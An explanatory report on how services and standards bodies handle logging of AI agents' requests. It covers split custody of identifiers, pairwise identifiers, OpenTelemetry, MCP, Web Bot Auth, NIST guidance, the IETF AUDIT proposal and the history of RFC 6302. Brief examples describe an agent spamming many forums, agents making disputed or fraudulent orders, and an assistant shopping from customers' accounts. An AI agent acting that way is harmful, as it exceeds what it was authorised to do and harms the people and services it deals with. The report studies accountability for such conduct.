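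Cloud companies' advice on how long to keep logs varies widely. AWS suggests 7 to 14 days for debugging logs, 30 to 90 days for operational logs and one to seven years for compliance logs. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* calls the company's 30-day default insufficient for most investigations, recommends keeping logs searchable for 90 to 180 days, and describes cheaper storage that can extend total retention to 12 years. Both companies sell log storage. Their systems set retention periods for whole logs or tables, not for parts of an entry.

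Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a default period that developers can extend when an incident needs investigation, and keeping them longer from the start for agents in riskier settings, such as those that help with financial decisions. An airline could do the same, but extending the period helps only if somebody notices the problem before the deletion date.

### Who may join the parts again

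Separating identifiers from contents protects nobody if any employee can rejoin them. The airline could let its fraud team see identifiers, times and outcomes every day but encrypt the contents with a key that the team doesn't hold. To open the order from run-7f3a, an analyst would need a complaint number and a colleague's approval, and would see only that run's records. Felten advised that staff who don't need a piece of personal data shouldn't be shown even a hash of it, since the hash only takes up space on the screen.

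How much a log reveals also depends on how it is searched. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an interface that would let auditors search by session, agent, principal, tool or time, subject to access controls. A search by session retrieves one errand, while a search by principal can retrieve everything a person's agents have done. The airline could reasonably require a stronger justification for searching by principal, such as a court order or the traveller's own request.

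A log of every look-up makes abuse easier to detect. It should record who looked, when and for which case, but not copy what they found. The log is itself sensitive because it shows who is under suspicion, so someone outside the fraud team should review it.

Logging look-ups is harder when two organisations each hold half of the secret needed for a trace. In the Chinese system, each government body can log its own step, but He and colleagues explain that nobody can combine the two logs into a complete trace without both halves. The authorities also don't notify the people they trace. He and colleagues suggest an oversight body with the power to demand both logs, but accept that this would create another organisation able to connect names with agents. Published totals would reveal less. If one body reported 500 traces and the other 700, the public would know that something was wrong without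 learning anybody's name.

### Misconduct across several services

The three purposes of joined records were to find who is responsible, to stop an incident and explain it, and to inform the public. The techniques affect them differently:

| Technique | Finding who is responsible | Stopping and explaining an incident | Informing the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise identifiers | Survives if the provider answers | Survives within one service | Totals for each service, but no count of agents across services |
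| Trace number encrypted to an auditor | Survives through the auditor | Explaining survives, but stopping is slow | The auditor could publish totals |
| Opaque reference | Survives if the sender keeps the mapping | The service can block the sender, but needs its help to find the cause | Mostly survives |
| Hash of the contents | Survives if someone produces the text | Badly weakened, since the service can't search the text | Survives if the service sorts requests on arrival |
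| Split custody | Survives if both holders cooperate | The service can still block an agent it can't name | Counts agents, but not people |
| Redaction | Usually survives | Survives unless the tool removed the evidence | Survives |
| Early deletion of contents | Survives for orders kept longer | Depends on how soon someone notices | Survives if the service counts in time |

The main drawback of pairwise identifiers, which give an agent a different identifier at each service, is that they make it harder to detect one agent's misconduct across several services. Suppose an agent posts five spam messages on each of 40 forums, and a forum investigates only after 20 messages from the same agent. If the forums pooled their logs, they would see 200 messages from one agent if it used the same identifier everywhere, but with pairwise identifiers they would see what looked like 40 agents with five messages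 each. The agent's provider could add up the messages, but only if it monitored its own agents or the forums reported cases they considered too small to investigate.

The forums and the provider could compromise by using an identifier that is the same for all the forums but changes every day:

`identifier = HMAC-SHA-256(secret key, "forums" | date | instance)`

The forums could then catch the spammer that afternoon but couldn't follow an ordinary user from one month to the next. They could still see which forums that user's agent had visited on a given day, which may reveal too much if one of them is about addiction or debt.

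The Chinese system gives each agent one public identifier for all services. He et al. acknowledge that services can combine their records of an agent, and that an agent that books one household's appointments may reveal whose it is. All services can recognise a misbehaving agent, but they can't tell when its owner returns with a new one. Only the central registry can cut off all of a person's agents, at the formal request of an authorised government body.

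All these arrangements need someone other than the suspect to hold the information that completes the record. A suspect who runs an agent on their own computer holds the key to the pairwise identifiers and the mapping behind any opaque reference, so an investigator would have to ask the suspect for them.

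## What current standards say about logging agent requests

Engineers usually base a service's logs on a published standard, or on a software library that follows one. As of the end of 2026, the standards they are likely to use call for much less than Chan, Kühlewind and others have proposed, and most of the provisions about agents apply to the agent's provider.

### How to read MUST, SHOULD and MAY

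The IETF publishes its finished documents as RFCs and gives certain capitalised words fixed meanings in them. Scott Bradner set these out in 1997 in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*:

- MUST marks an absolute requirement.
- SHOULD marks something to do unless there is a good reason not to. Anyone who skips it has to weigh the consequences first.
- MAY marks a free choice.

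If a standard included the line "services SHOULD log the agent identifier", the airline could leave the identifier out because of a privacy law and still truthfully claim to follow the standard. It couldn't make that claim if the word were MUST. The IETF clarified in 2017 that these words have only their everyday meanings when written in lower case. The IETF can't force anyone to follow a standard, so even a MUST binds only those who choose to follow it.

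Bradner told authors to use words like MUST sparingly, where they are needed for systems to work together or to avoid causing harm. The need to work together doesn't fit logging well, because the agency's agent can book a seat whether or not the airline records the request. Someone who wants a MUST for logging therefore has to argue that logging would prevent harm.

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless renewed. The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz is an individual draft, which means that no working group has adopted it and that any MUST in it expresses only what its authors want. It expires on 11 March 2027. Under a standard notice on its first page, it should be cited only as "work in progress".

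### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common format for recording their own activity. Many logging products can read the format. The project's "semantic conventions" are agreed names for the fields. It grades each field on its own scale, from "required" through "recommended" to "opt-in". Software leaves out an opt-in field unless somebody switches it on.

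One set of conventions covers generative AI. In early 2026 the project still labelled it as in development, which means that the field names could change. These were the main fields for agents at that time:

| What it records | Field | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent ran | `gen_ai.agent.id` | Expected if the agent has an identifier |
| Which conversation it belonged to | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Expected if available |
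| Instructions and messages | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in |
| What the agent sent to a tool and got back | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |

The conversation identifier is the closer match to an instance because one configured agent can hold thousands of conversations. The delegation chain has no equally specific field.

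OpenTelemetry leaves contents out by default because they are sensitive and often very large. A company that wants them can put them in the record itself, or store them elsewhere and put only a reference in the record. OpenTelemetry favours separate storage for live systems with sensitive data, since the company can then give the contents stricter access rules than the rest of the log.

These conventions are for whoever runs the agent. If the travel agency followed them, its log would show that a particular conversation led to a call to the airline's booking tool. It would show which cabin the agent asked for only if someone had turned on recording of that detail.

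The airline would more likely use OpenTelemetry's conventions for ordinary web requests, which have been stable since 2023. A server that follows them records the method and path, and normally the sender's address and User-Agent string. It records other headers only if the operator lists them. The conventions have a field for the size of a request's body but none for its text. With the default settings, the airline would therefore log "AgencyBot/3.1" but not the order or the `Signature-Agent` header, which it could verify. The log might include the details of a fare search, because the conventions include the part of a web address after the question mark, where many sites put the route and dates.

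OpenTelemetry can also link records across companies because it supports Trace Context, a web standard in which each request carries a trace number that the next system can reuse. Kühlewind and Birkholz think this could be a basis for audit trails but would need additions for identity, delegation and authorisation. Without these additions, the airline and the agency could match their records of the order but would not learn who had authorised it.

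### The Model Context Protocol

Agents increasingly reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. The tool's owner runs an MCP server, and the agent's software includes an MCP client that calls the server. If the airline offered its booking system through MCP, it would run the server and the agency's agent would use the client.

In September 2026, the software engineer Kapil Duraphe complained in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that MCP has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. Duraphe writes that, until an incident makes them look, most companies assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it. Since a July 2026 release of MCP, a company's IT department can use its existing login system, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID, to decide which agents may connect to which internal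 systems. Duraphe welcomes this as a real improvement, but a record that an agent had permission to use the payroll system doesn't show what it did there.

The November 2025 version of the MCP specification includes a feature called logging, which lets the server send status messages to the client, mostly for debugging. These messages must not contain passwords or personal information. They go from the service to the agent, so they don't replace the service's own record of the agent's requests.

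That version also lists security measures for tools, including that clients SHOULD log tool use for audit purposes. The list for servers covers checking inputs, controlling access, limiting the rate of calls and cleaning up outputs, but not logging. The airline's server can therefore follow the whole list without recording the booking, although the agency's software should record it. Duraphe is right that a format is missing. The specification doesn't define what an audit record contains, so two companies could both follow the recommendation and still produce logs that can't be matched to each other.

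A connecting client also gives the server its product name and version, without proof. By early 2026, OpenTelemetry had added conventions for recording the client and server sides of an MCP call, including the tool's name. A server that adopts them gets a common format, which MCP itself lacks, but recording the details of the call is again opt-in.

### Web Bot Auth and the receiving service

A working group has taken up Web Bot Auth, so it is more than an individual proposal, but it isn't yet a finished standard. Meunier and Major advise services to log the verified signing address, which covers only the part of the identifier that names the provider or product.

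Logging is also incidental to the protocol. An airline can check a signature, accept the request and forget the signature a moment later.

The address is also limited as evidence. If the agency denies in March that it signed the November order, the airline needs the signature headers, the covered parts of the request and the public key, not just a note that the signature was valid. It needs its own copy of the key because the agency may have replaced it since November. A service that wants proof rather than a label for its own use has to save all of these on its own initiative.

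### NIST's work on agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency that writes much of the government's technical guidance. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The centre asked the public, among other things, how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how to tie those actions back to a person's authorisation. The paper focused on agents that organisations use in their own systems, which is an easier setting than a public website that strangers' agents visit.

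The agency followed this with a series of blog posts on identity, authentication and authorisation for agents. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out on 27 October. These posts can influence how companies build systems, but they don't require anyone to keep a log.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) sets rules for US federal agencies' systems. Each audit record must show what happened, when and where, what caused it, how it turned out, and the identity of any "individuals, subjects, or objects/entities" involved. NIST's definition of a subject includes processes as well as people, so if an agent files a form on a federal website, and the site treats this as an event it has to log, the record should identify the agent as far as the site can.

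For systems where a failure would do the most damage, the same document calls for evidence that a person, "or process acting on behalf of an individual", took certain actions. The quoted phrase describes AI agents fairly well, although NIST wrote it long before they could do tasks such as booking flights. Each organisation decides which events to log, which actions need such evidence and how long to keep the records. An optional addition limits the personal information in audit records to what a privacy assessment supports. A private airline doesn't have to follow any of this unless a contract or another law requires it to.

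### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insuring agents. A company that sells agents can hire an auditor to check its product against the standard, then show the certificate to cautious customers.

As first published in 2025, the standard makes it mandatory for a certified company to log its system's processes, actions and outputs, so that people can investigate incidents and explain what the system did. The requirement applies only "where permitted". Its main wording covers what the agent did and produced, but not a full identifier or each handover between agents. It is therefore less demanding than the execution-chain logging that Reid and colleagues call foundational.

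Logging is "mandatory" only for getting the certificate, which is voluntary, and the duty falls on the seller of the agent. If the travel agency's booking agent had a certificate, the airline could reasonably expect that someone on the other side had a log of the disputed order. The airline would have no logging duty towards the agency, and the certificate alone wouldn't entitle it to see the agency's log.

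### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) is the proposal closest to a common standard for both sides. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the IETF to set up a working group to turn their architecture into standards. The usual first step is a Birds of a Feather (BoF) session, an open discussion of a topic that may be ready for new work. Wood explains in *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* that a BoF that aims to form a working group has to confirm that the topic has enough agreement and energy behind it and a tight enough scope.

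*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a request for a session at the July meeting in Vienna, describes logs and authorisation systems that each capture part of what happened but offer no common way to connect the parts. Most of the work would extend existing standards, including HTTP and OAuth. Only the data model for the records would be entirely new. Kühlewind announced the idea on 19 May 2026.

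The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the request's history gives no reason. The IETF probably didn't decline it out of reluctance to discuss agents, since three of the five BoFs it held in Vienna were about how AI agents communicate and coordinate.

#### What the group would and wouldn't standardise

Birkholz circulated the proposed charter in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026). It has four planned products:

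1. a description of the architecture, for information only
2. standards for the records, including agent identity, delegation and changes in authorisation
3. standards for carrying this information in HTTP requests or OAuth tokens
4. a guide to running such systems securely and with regard for privacy.

The third could matter most to services. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest headers with names such as `Audit-Actor`, `Audit-On-Behalf-Of` and `Audit-Delegation-Chain`. The airline would then receive, in a standard form, the parts of a full identifier that Web Bot Auth leaves out.

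But under the charter, the group "will not define auditing policies or compliance frameworks". It would define what a record looks like, while who must keep one and for how long would be left to companies, regulators and contracts. The guide is the most likely place for advice to services on what to keep.

#### The objections

In a reply on the mailing list on 20 May, Thomas Fossati noted a lot of overlap with four existing groups, which work on workload identity, OAuth, transparency logs and attestation. Fossati called this "both good and bad" and urged the proposers to alert those groups. Birkholz forwarded the charter to the attestation group the same day. The overlap is partly deliberate because the architecture reuses what those groups produce, so AUDIT would depend on several documents that other people are still changing.

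Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who is building a product for delegating credentials to agents and so has a commercial interest in the answer, raised a second objection. Sweeney pointed out that the design works well when a service uses OAuth, but that many shops don't. A consumer's agent may visit dozens of retail sites where the only proof of identity is a session cookie, the data that keeps a customer logged in. These shops can't tell that anyone has delegated anything unless they check signatures. Sweeney asked for a receipt that covers the contents of an action whether or not the shop uses OAuth, and for guidance on delegation chains in which one link relies on a cookie or an API key.

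Kühlewind replied that working out how to combine delegation chains was outside the group's scope, but agreed that the architecture should work with other forms of authorisation and thought the charter already allowed this. This answers only half of the objection, because although the group could design a record that any shop can fill in, a shop that sees only a customer's cookie would have nothing to put in the delegation field. Amazon was in roughly this position when Perplexity's assistant shopped from customers' accounts.

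#### The November session

The IETF gave AUDIT a 90-minute session at its November meeting in San Francisco, with a rule against presenting drafts of solutions. The agenda gave Kühlewind ten minutes for an overview of the architecture, under the headings "Logging vs Auditing" and "Privacy & Scope". Three speakers then had five minutes each, one on uses for ordinary users, one on uses for companies that set up cloud systems, and one on auditing audio and text. The longest item was half an hour of open discussion about the scope and charter.

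Kühlewind and Birkholz base their proposal on a distinction between logging and auditing. In their example, a log contains only "payment executed", and an audit would connect that entry to the person's request, any approvals, and the handovers in between. They intend the proposal for establishing after the fact what happened, and leave live monitoring and blocking out of scope. A forum that wants to stop an agent while it is spamming would therefore still need its own log.

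The second heading covers privacy, which the May charter mentioned only when describing the guide. The September draft of the architecture has a section on privacy.

The IETF's steering group has to approve a charter before a BoF can lead to a working group, and in early December it was still unclear whether that would happen. Flanagan wrote on 1 December that people had struggled with identifying agents in several San Francisco sessions, including this one, and left asking why we want to identify them at all.

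### Who has to log what

| Document | Status | What it covers | Who would log | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry for generative AI | In development, early 2026 | Agent and conversation identifiers; contents | Mainly the agent's provider | Identifiers expected if available; contents opt-in |
| OpenTelemetry for web requests | Stable | Address and User-Agent; no body text | Service | Mostly recommended; other headers opt-in |
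| MCP | Published; details from November 2025 | Use of tools, in no set format | Agent's software | SHOULD |
| Web Bot Auth | Working group's draft | Verified signing address | Service | Advice |
| NIST SP 800-53 | In force | Events and identities | US federal agencies | Required |
| NIST's posts on agent identity | Blog series | Identity and authorisation | Nobody in particular | None |
| AIUC-1 | Published; details from 2025 | Actions and outputs | Agent's seller | Required for the certificate |
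| AUDIT architecture | Individual draft | Both, with contents by hash if needed | Every party | Proposal |

Most guidance for services treats an agent like any other visitor. Of the documents written for agents, Web Bot Auth gives a receiving service the clearest advice, but it covers nothing beyond the signing address. AUDIT would give the service its own record to keep, but it has no official standing. None of the documents in the table requires a private service to store an agent's full identifier together with the contents of its request. Reid and colleagues' recommendations depend on infrastructure that they say is missing, including standards for agent identity.

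In the flight dispute, if the agency and the airline both used OpenTelemetry with its default settings, the agency's log would identify the conversation and the airline's would show a successful booking, but neither log would contain the order.

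## Whether a standard can encourage logging without requiring it

The people who draft standards for agents disagree about how a standard should handle logging. It could require services to keep the full identifier with the contents of each request, recommend that they do so where the law allows, or only define the identifier and let each service decide what to keep.

### The three positions

The best argument for requiring logs is that abusers can choose their targets. If half of all ticket sites keep records, a scalper can use the other half, and the sites that log will mostly have paid to record honest customers. Bradner's guidelines for the IETF allow a MUST where it prevents harm, so a logging requirement could fit the IETF's rules. The requirement could also be limited to some actions. Emirdag, for example, would require records only for material actions such as payments.

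Those who prefer a recommendation doubt that one rule can suit both a bank and a recipe site, or both France and Texas. They can also point out that a recommendation may affect services whose staff never read it. If the developers of a popular web server follow the recommendation and add agent identifiers to its default log, every service that keeps the default will start recording them.

The third position is based on what standards bodies are good at. Engineers can test whether two programs interpret an identifier the same way, but they have no special authority to weigh a scam victim's interests against a traveller's privacy. Once the identifier has a standard form, lawmakers, insurers and customers can each ask for the records they need, and can later ask for different ones without the standard having to be rewritten. The proposed AUDIT charter takes roughly this approach by leaving auditing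 policies to others.

### Who pays for a log and who benefits

Suppose that eleven small hotels take bookings from AI agents, and each must decide whether to log the full identifier with the contents of every order. With invented numbers, one hotel's log has these effects in a year:

| Effect of one hotel's log | Value |
|---|---|
| Storage, software and staff time | −€2,000 |
| Leaks and legal demands (a 2% chance of losing €100,000) | −€2,000 |
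| Disputes the hotel settles and abusers it blocks | +€2,500 |
| Warnings to the other ten hotels, worth €200 to each | +€2,000 |
| Redress for people whom agents have harmed | +€3,000 |

The log produces €7,500 of benefits for €4,000, but the hotel pays the whole €4,000 and receives only €2,500. Its final result also depends on whether the other hotels send it warnings:

| | The other ten log | The other ten don't log |
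|---|---|---|
| This hotel logs | +€500 | −€1,500 |
| This hotel doesn't log | +€2,000 | €0 |

Whatever the others do, the hotel is €1,500 better off without a log. If all eleven skip logging for this reason, each gains nothing, whereas each would have gained €500 if they had all logged. A requirement could solve this problem, but a recommendation leaves every hotel with the same reason not to log.

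However, the example leaves out the guests' loss of privacy, which the hotel doesn't bear either. If the guests would together pay more than €3,500 a year to keep their requests out of the log, the log does more harm than good, and a requirement would multiply the harm by eleven.

Jennings (2011), in *Last Call*, raised the incentive problem when the IETF was about to recommend that servers record more about their visitors. Jennings objected that on many servers this would make the owner "a subpoena target", might break privacy laws in some countries, and would not help the owner run or improve the service.

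### What could change a hotel's decision

Several things could make logging worthwhile for the hotel. Each row here changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example alone, starting from the loss of €1,500:

| What changes | Invented effect | Hotel's new result |
|---|---|---|
| Common format | Software the hotel already uses cuts the running cost from €2,000 to €700 | −€200 |
| Certification | A certificate costs €1,000 and brings in €1,800 of profit | −€700 |
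| Insurance | The insurer takes €600 off the premium | −€900 |
| Liability | The hotel avoids €2,000 in expected payments to victims who can't find the responsible party | +€500 |
| Access conditions | Assistants send bookings worth €2,500 in profit only to hotels that keep records | +€1,000 |
| Procurement | A company's travel contract, worth €4,000 in profit, requires records | +€2,500 |

A standards body can provide the common format. The format alone isn't enough here, but adding the insurance discount would leave the hotel €400 ahead. The other changes depend on insurers, customers, lawmakers and the companies that run agents. Chan and colleagues suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that businesses may want certification, insurance or proof of identity before they rely on agents. This prediction is plausible, but it isn't evidence that insurers will reward a hotel for keeping logs.

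Access conditions usually apply to the agent as well. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues propose that services which handle payments could admit agents without IDs but limit how many requests they may send. This would encourage agents to identify themselves, but a service could check the ID and then discard it. The incentive for the service to keep a record has to come from the agent's side, for example from an assistant that prefers hotels which issue receipts.

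HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, spread as a voluntary convention. Chan and colleagues note that it became normal without central enforcement, because people learned of its security benefits and browser makers, search engines and other organisations promoted it. Browsers also warn visitors about sites that lack it. But a browser can check for HTTPS on every visit, and a guest can't see whether a hotel keeps a log. A receipt would give the assistant something to check, although the hotel could issue one and still delete its own copy.

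Google's anti-abuse team is more optimistic about incentives. In its slides, the team describes them as "aligned", because users want to automate tasks, agents are meant to succeed and website owners want users. The team expects the companies that run agents to share data about abusive users, because those users damage the companies' reputations. It also wants a way for a site to tell an agent's operator that an interaction was bad, so the operator can stop the abuse at its source. If a hotel's report led to fewer fake bookings the next day, the log would be worth more than €2,500 to the hotel. That benefit is a good reason to record identifiers and complaints, but a much weaker reason to keep the contents of every ordinary booking.

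### The 2011 recommendation to log port numbers

The IETF has already recommended that services keep an identifier mainly for other people's benefit. The recommendation that Jennings criticised became RFC 6302, *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011).

The global pool of unused IPv4 addresses, the older and shorter kind of IP address, ran out in February 2011. Internet providers responded by putting many customers behind one address. To send each reply to the right customer, the provider's equipment also uses a port, a number that accompanies the address. In this invented example, two customers contact the airline in the same second:

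```
time      shared address   port    customer
10:02:11  203.0.113.24     40112   Ana
10:02:11  203.0.113.24     51877   Ben
```

The internet provider can find Ben in its records and tell the police which customer to investigate only if the airline logged port 51877 as well as the time and address. Even the port isn't always enough, because Jennings pointed out that some equipment gives two customers the same address and port at the same moment, as long as they are contacting different servers.

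Durand and colleagues recommended that servers which log visitors' addresses also log:

- the sender's port number
- the time, accurate to the second and preferably in UTC
- the type of connection and the server's own port, where a service uses more than one.

"Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers" (RFC 6302) gives its logging advice using the word RECOMMENDED, which has the same force in an IETF document as SHOULD. It doesn't tell operators to start logging if they don't already, and it leaves retention periods out of scope. It says operators should protect their logs because tampering could destroy evidence, but it has no section on privacy. The IETF published it as a Best Current Practice, a label for advice that has the community's consensus.

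### Why most servers still didn't log ports

Seven years later, port logging was still "exceptional, rather than routine", according to O'Reilly (2018), in *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*. O'Reilly wanted police to be able to trace suspects, and read the documentation of 16 common server programs to see what they could log:

| What the program could do | Programs out of 16 |
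|---|---|
| Log the port in some way | 13 |
| Log the port without switching to a much more detailed log | 11 |
| Offer a standard log format that includes the port | 1 |

The one program in the last row was OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely. All five web programs, including Apache and nginx, could log ports easily, but none did so by default. O'Reilly's survey covers what the software could do and doesn't measure how many servers logged ports. It does show that the developers of most popular programs hadn't put the recommendation into their defaults.

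Storage wasn't the obstacle. A port adds about six bytes to an entry, so a service with 10 million requests a day would need only 60 megabytes more a day. O'Reilly gives several other reasons:

- Administrators didn't know that the port mattered, and even the software guides that explained how to log it didn't explain why.
- Many log-reading tools expect entries in a fixed format, so an extra field can break them.
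- Large sites often receive visitors through intermediate machines that replace the original port with one of their own.

Services may be more willing to log agent identifiers than port numbers, because the identifiers are more useful to them. An airline can use an instance identifier to block one run of an agent the same day, but it can't use a port number until the internet provider looks it up. But full identifiers take more space than port numbers, carry more legal risk and can break old tools.

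O'Reilly therefore directed most of the new recommendations at software developers, who should explain why ports matter and include a standard log format that records the port. They could also write connection details to a second log to avoid breaking existing tools. This suggests that changing a few popular programs could lead more services to record agent identifiers than a clause addressed to millions of services would. Many services would then start recording identifiers without deciding to, and perhaps without noticing.

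O'Reilly also considered leaving the job to internet providers, which could record every site each customer contacts. O'Reilly cites an estimate that this would take 150 megabytes per customer a month, or 150 terabytes a month for a provider with a million customers. It would also give the provider a record of where all its customers go online, whereas logging by services spreads that information among many companies, each of which sees only its own visitors.

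### Two drafts in opposite directions

O'Reilly first tried to publish these proposals without the approval of an IETF working group. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, blocked this in a conflict review (2018) because it judged that logging recommendations for servers needed the IETF's own review. O'Reilly then asked the responsible working group to adopt the draft.

In *WG adoption call* (2018), the mailing-list debate that followed, O'Reilly admitted that RFC 6302 "has not had the hoped for impact" and complained that the IETF heavily favoured privacy over the rights of crime victims. O'Reilly's example was that the IETF had designed temporary addresses, which hide the source of traffic, without considering the effect on investigations. Farrell (2018) replied that a mechanism which assists surveillance does so whatever its author intends. Farrell added that the world has tens of thousands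 of law enforcement agencies, and that protocols couldn't protect users if they gave all of these agencies the data they wanted. Farrell was willing to discuss what investigators need, but thought a demand to "record it all just in case" was no longer appropriate.

On the day that O'Reilly wrote, 22 April 2018, Amelia Andersdotter of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 submitted a draft that would have reversed the old advice. Andersdotter (2018), in *An update to RFC6302 on Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers*, recommended that services:

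- keep a visitor's whole address only as long as they need it to provide the service
- cut addresses short before logging them, and delete the logs after three days
- leave out unnecessary identifiers, including ports and times
- record who looks at the logs, when and why.

A shortened address is much less useful for tracing anyone. The airline would store 203.0.113.24 as 203.0.0.0, which could stand for any of 65,536 addresses. Andersdotter chose three days partly because that covers a weekend, which is convenient for server operators.

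Andersdotter also argued that RFC 6302 had become out of date. When the IETF approved it in 2011, its advice fitted EU law, which required telecommunications companies to keep data that would let authorities trace their customers. The EU's highest court later rejected such blanket retention, so the advice no longer fitted. If the RFC had included the words "where permitted", its advice would have narrowed along with the law.

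Neither draft succeeded. Zuniga (2018), writing for the working group's chairs, reported "clearly no rough consensus" to adopt O'Reilly's draft. The chairs thought it more important to decide whether the IETF should say anything about logging at all, and if not, whether to retire RFC 6302. Andersdotter's draft expired that November after a single version. The RFC Editor's official page for this advice, *BCP 162*, still lists only RFC 6302.

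### The IETF on wiretapping and mass surveillance

An older decision helps explain why the group hesitated. In *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000), the IETF announced that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. One reason was that national laws differ widely, so bodies with authority over a single jurisdiction are better placed to meet those requirements.

An airline that logs a request isn't wiretapping, because the agent sent the request to the airline, so the policy doesn't rule out a logging clause. But the argument about national laws applies just as well to a rule on how long services in every country should keep agents' requests.

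The second decision followed the 2013 revelations about mass surveillance. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) records the IETF's agreement to make widespread, indiscriminate monitoring harder where it can. Farrell and Tschofenig define this monitoring to include collecting data about messages as well as their contents. They call it an attack whatever the motive, because a protocol can't let a well-meaning government collect data while stopping a criminal who uses the same technique. Anyone who writes an IETF standard must be able to explain how they considered this risk.

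One airline's record of its own orders is not pervasive monitoring. A clause that made every service keep full identifiers and contents in one searchable format would come much closer, because anyone who gained access to many of the logs could follow people from site to site. Farrell and Tschofenig also accept that some monitoring is beneficial, such as reading messages to filter spam, and that networks must remain manageable. Their document therefore leaves room for a logging clause, but whoever drafts the clause would have to justify the data it asks for.

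After those revelations, Moonesamy asked on the working group's mailing list whether RFC 6302 should change, and said one could argue that it was "surveillance-friendly". Sheppard (2014), one of its authors and then at AT&T, saw no compelling reason to change it, arguing that civil authorities should decide how far police powers extend and that the question was "far beyond an IETF discussion". People who want standards to leave logging out could make the same argument, because if the question is beyond the IETF, it is odd for the IETF to keep recommending one answer.

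### Three wordings of one clause

The dispute becomes more concrete with the text of a possible clause. Here are three versions:

- **Require:** "A service MUST log the full agent identifier with the contents of each request."
- **Recommend:** "A service SHOULD log the full agent identifier with the contents of each request, where permitted."
- **Limit:** "A service MAY log the full agent identifier with the contents of each request, and if so MUST limit access and retention."

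Their effects depend on who is reading:

| | A small forum | An airline under EU law | A shop that wants to profile its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require | Pays for a secure log or stops claiming to follow the standard | Can't follow the clause whenever the law forbids a record | Can tell critics that the standard obliges it to collect everything |
| Recommend | May skip logging if it has a good reason | Keeps what it can justify, such as disputed orders | Can cite the clause wherever the law is weak |
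| Limit | Can keep nothing, but must set rules for any log it has | Already has most of these duties | Must restrict its log, or give up the claim to follow the standard |

A logging requirement would burden the small forum most. If it were part of the same standard as the identifier, the forum might ignore the whole standard, and then it wouldn't recognise agents at all. The requirement wouldn't help the airline with EU law either, because the law lets a company keep personal data to meet a legal obligation, and a technical standard doesn't create one.

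The airline has the same legal duties whether or not the clause includes "where permitted", but the phrase alerts engineers that there is something to check. However, it gives users the least protection in countries with the weakest privacy laws, where a shop could keep every request for ten years and say that it was following the recommendation.

The limiting version addresses that shop most directly, but "limit" is vague. The shop could keep its logs for ten years, open them to its whole marketing department, and still comply. A stricter clause would tie retention and access to a stated purpose, such as settling disputes. Even then, outsiders can't see the log, so they would need an audit, a regulator or a leak to find out whether the shop followed the clause. This version also doesn't help a scam victim if the service chose not to log.

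A clause can also combine a SHOULD with a MUST. For example, it could recommend that services log payments and other consequential requests where permitted, and require every service that keeps such a log to limit access and retention. A forum could still choose not to keep one, and a shop couldn't cite the clause as a reason to log every search.

A standard could also let the sender ask for a record. The IETF's *Marking SIP Messages to Be Logged* (2018) describes a "log me" marker for the messages that set up internet phone calls. During the IETF's review, one reviewer asked whether callers should also have a "do not log me" marker, and wanted limits on a line saying that logged messages SHOULD be retained. A traveller's AI assistant could use a similar marker to ask an airline to keep a record of an order in case of a dispute. A request not to log would have to be a preference that the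 recipient could ignore, because scammers would send one too.

### Whether a recommendation hardens into a duty

Even engineers can read a SHOULD as a requirement. In an email exchange titled *draft-andersdotter* (2018), Mohamed Boucadair of the telecommunications company Orange doubted that the IETF could "mandate" how a server treats its users. Andersdotter replied that the draft's wording was a recommendation and pointed to the definition of SHOULD. Lawyers and purchasing managers are less likely to know that definition. The working group's chairs also asked members to consider what effects a document on logging could have outside the IETF.

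The easiest way to make a standard's advice binding is by contract. A travel company could require every hotel it deals with to follow the standard, using a checklist that treats each SHOULD as a requirement. Contracts already bind merchants to the payment card industry's security standard. A recommendation can also spread when other guidance cites it. M3AAWG's *Network Address Translation*, guidance from an industry group that fights online abuse, cites the IETF's RFC 6302, so a company could adopt the RFC's recommendation without reading the RFC itself.

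Courts can use a recommendation as evidence of what a careful company would do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A traveller's lawyer could argue similarly that a careful airline would have kept the order. The airline could best respond with a note, written before the dispute, explaining why it decided not to. Under Bradner's definition of SHOULD, companies are already expected to weigh such reasons.

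Regulators have a more formal route in the EU. Companies that follow certain European standards are presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that those standards cover, which makes it risky not to follow them. IETF documents don't have this status, but the people who write the European standards could borrow from them.

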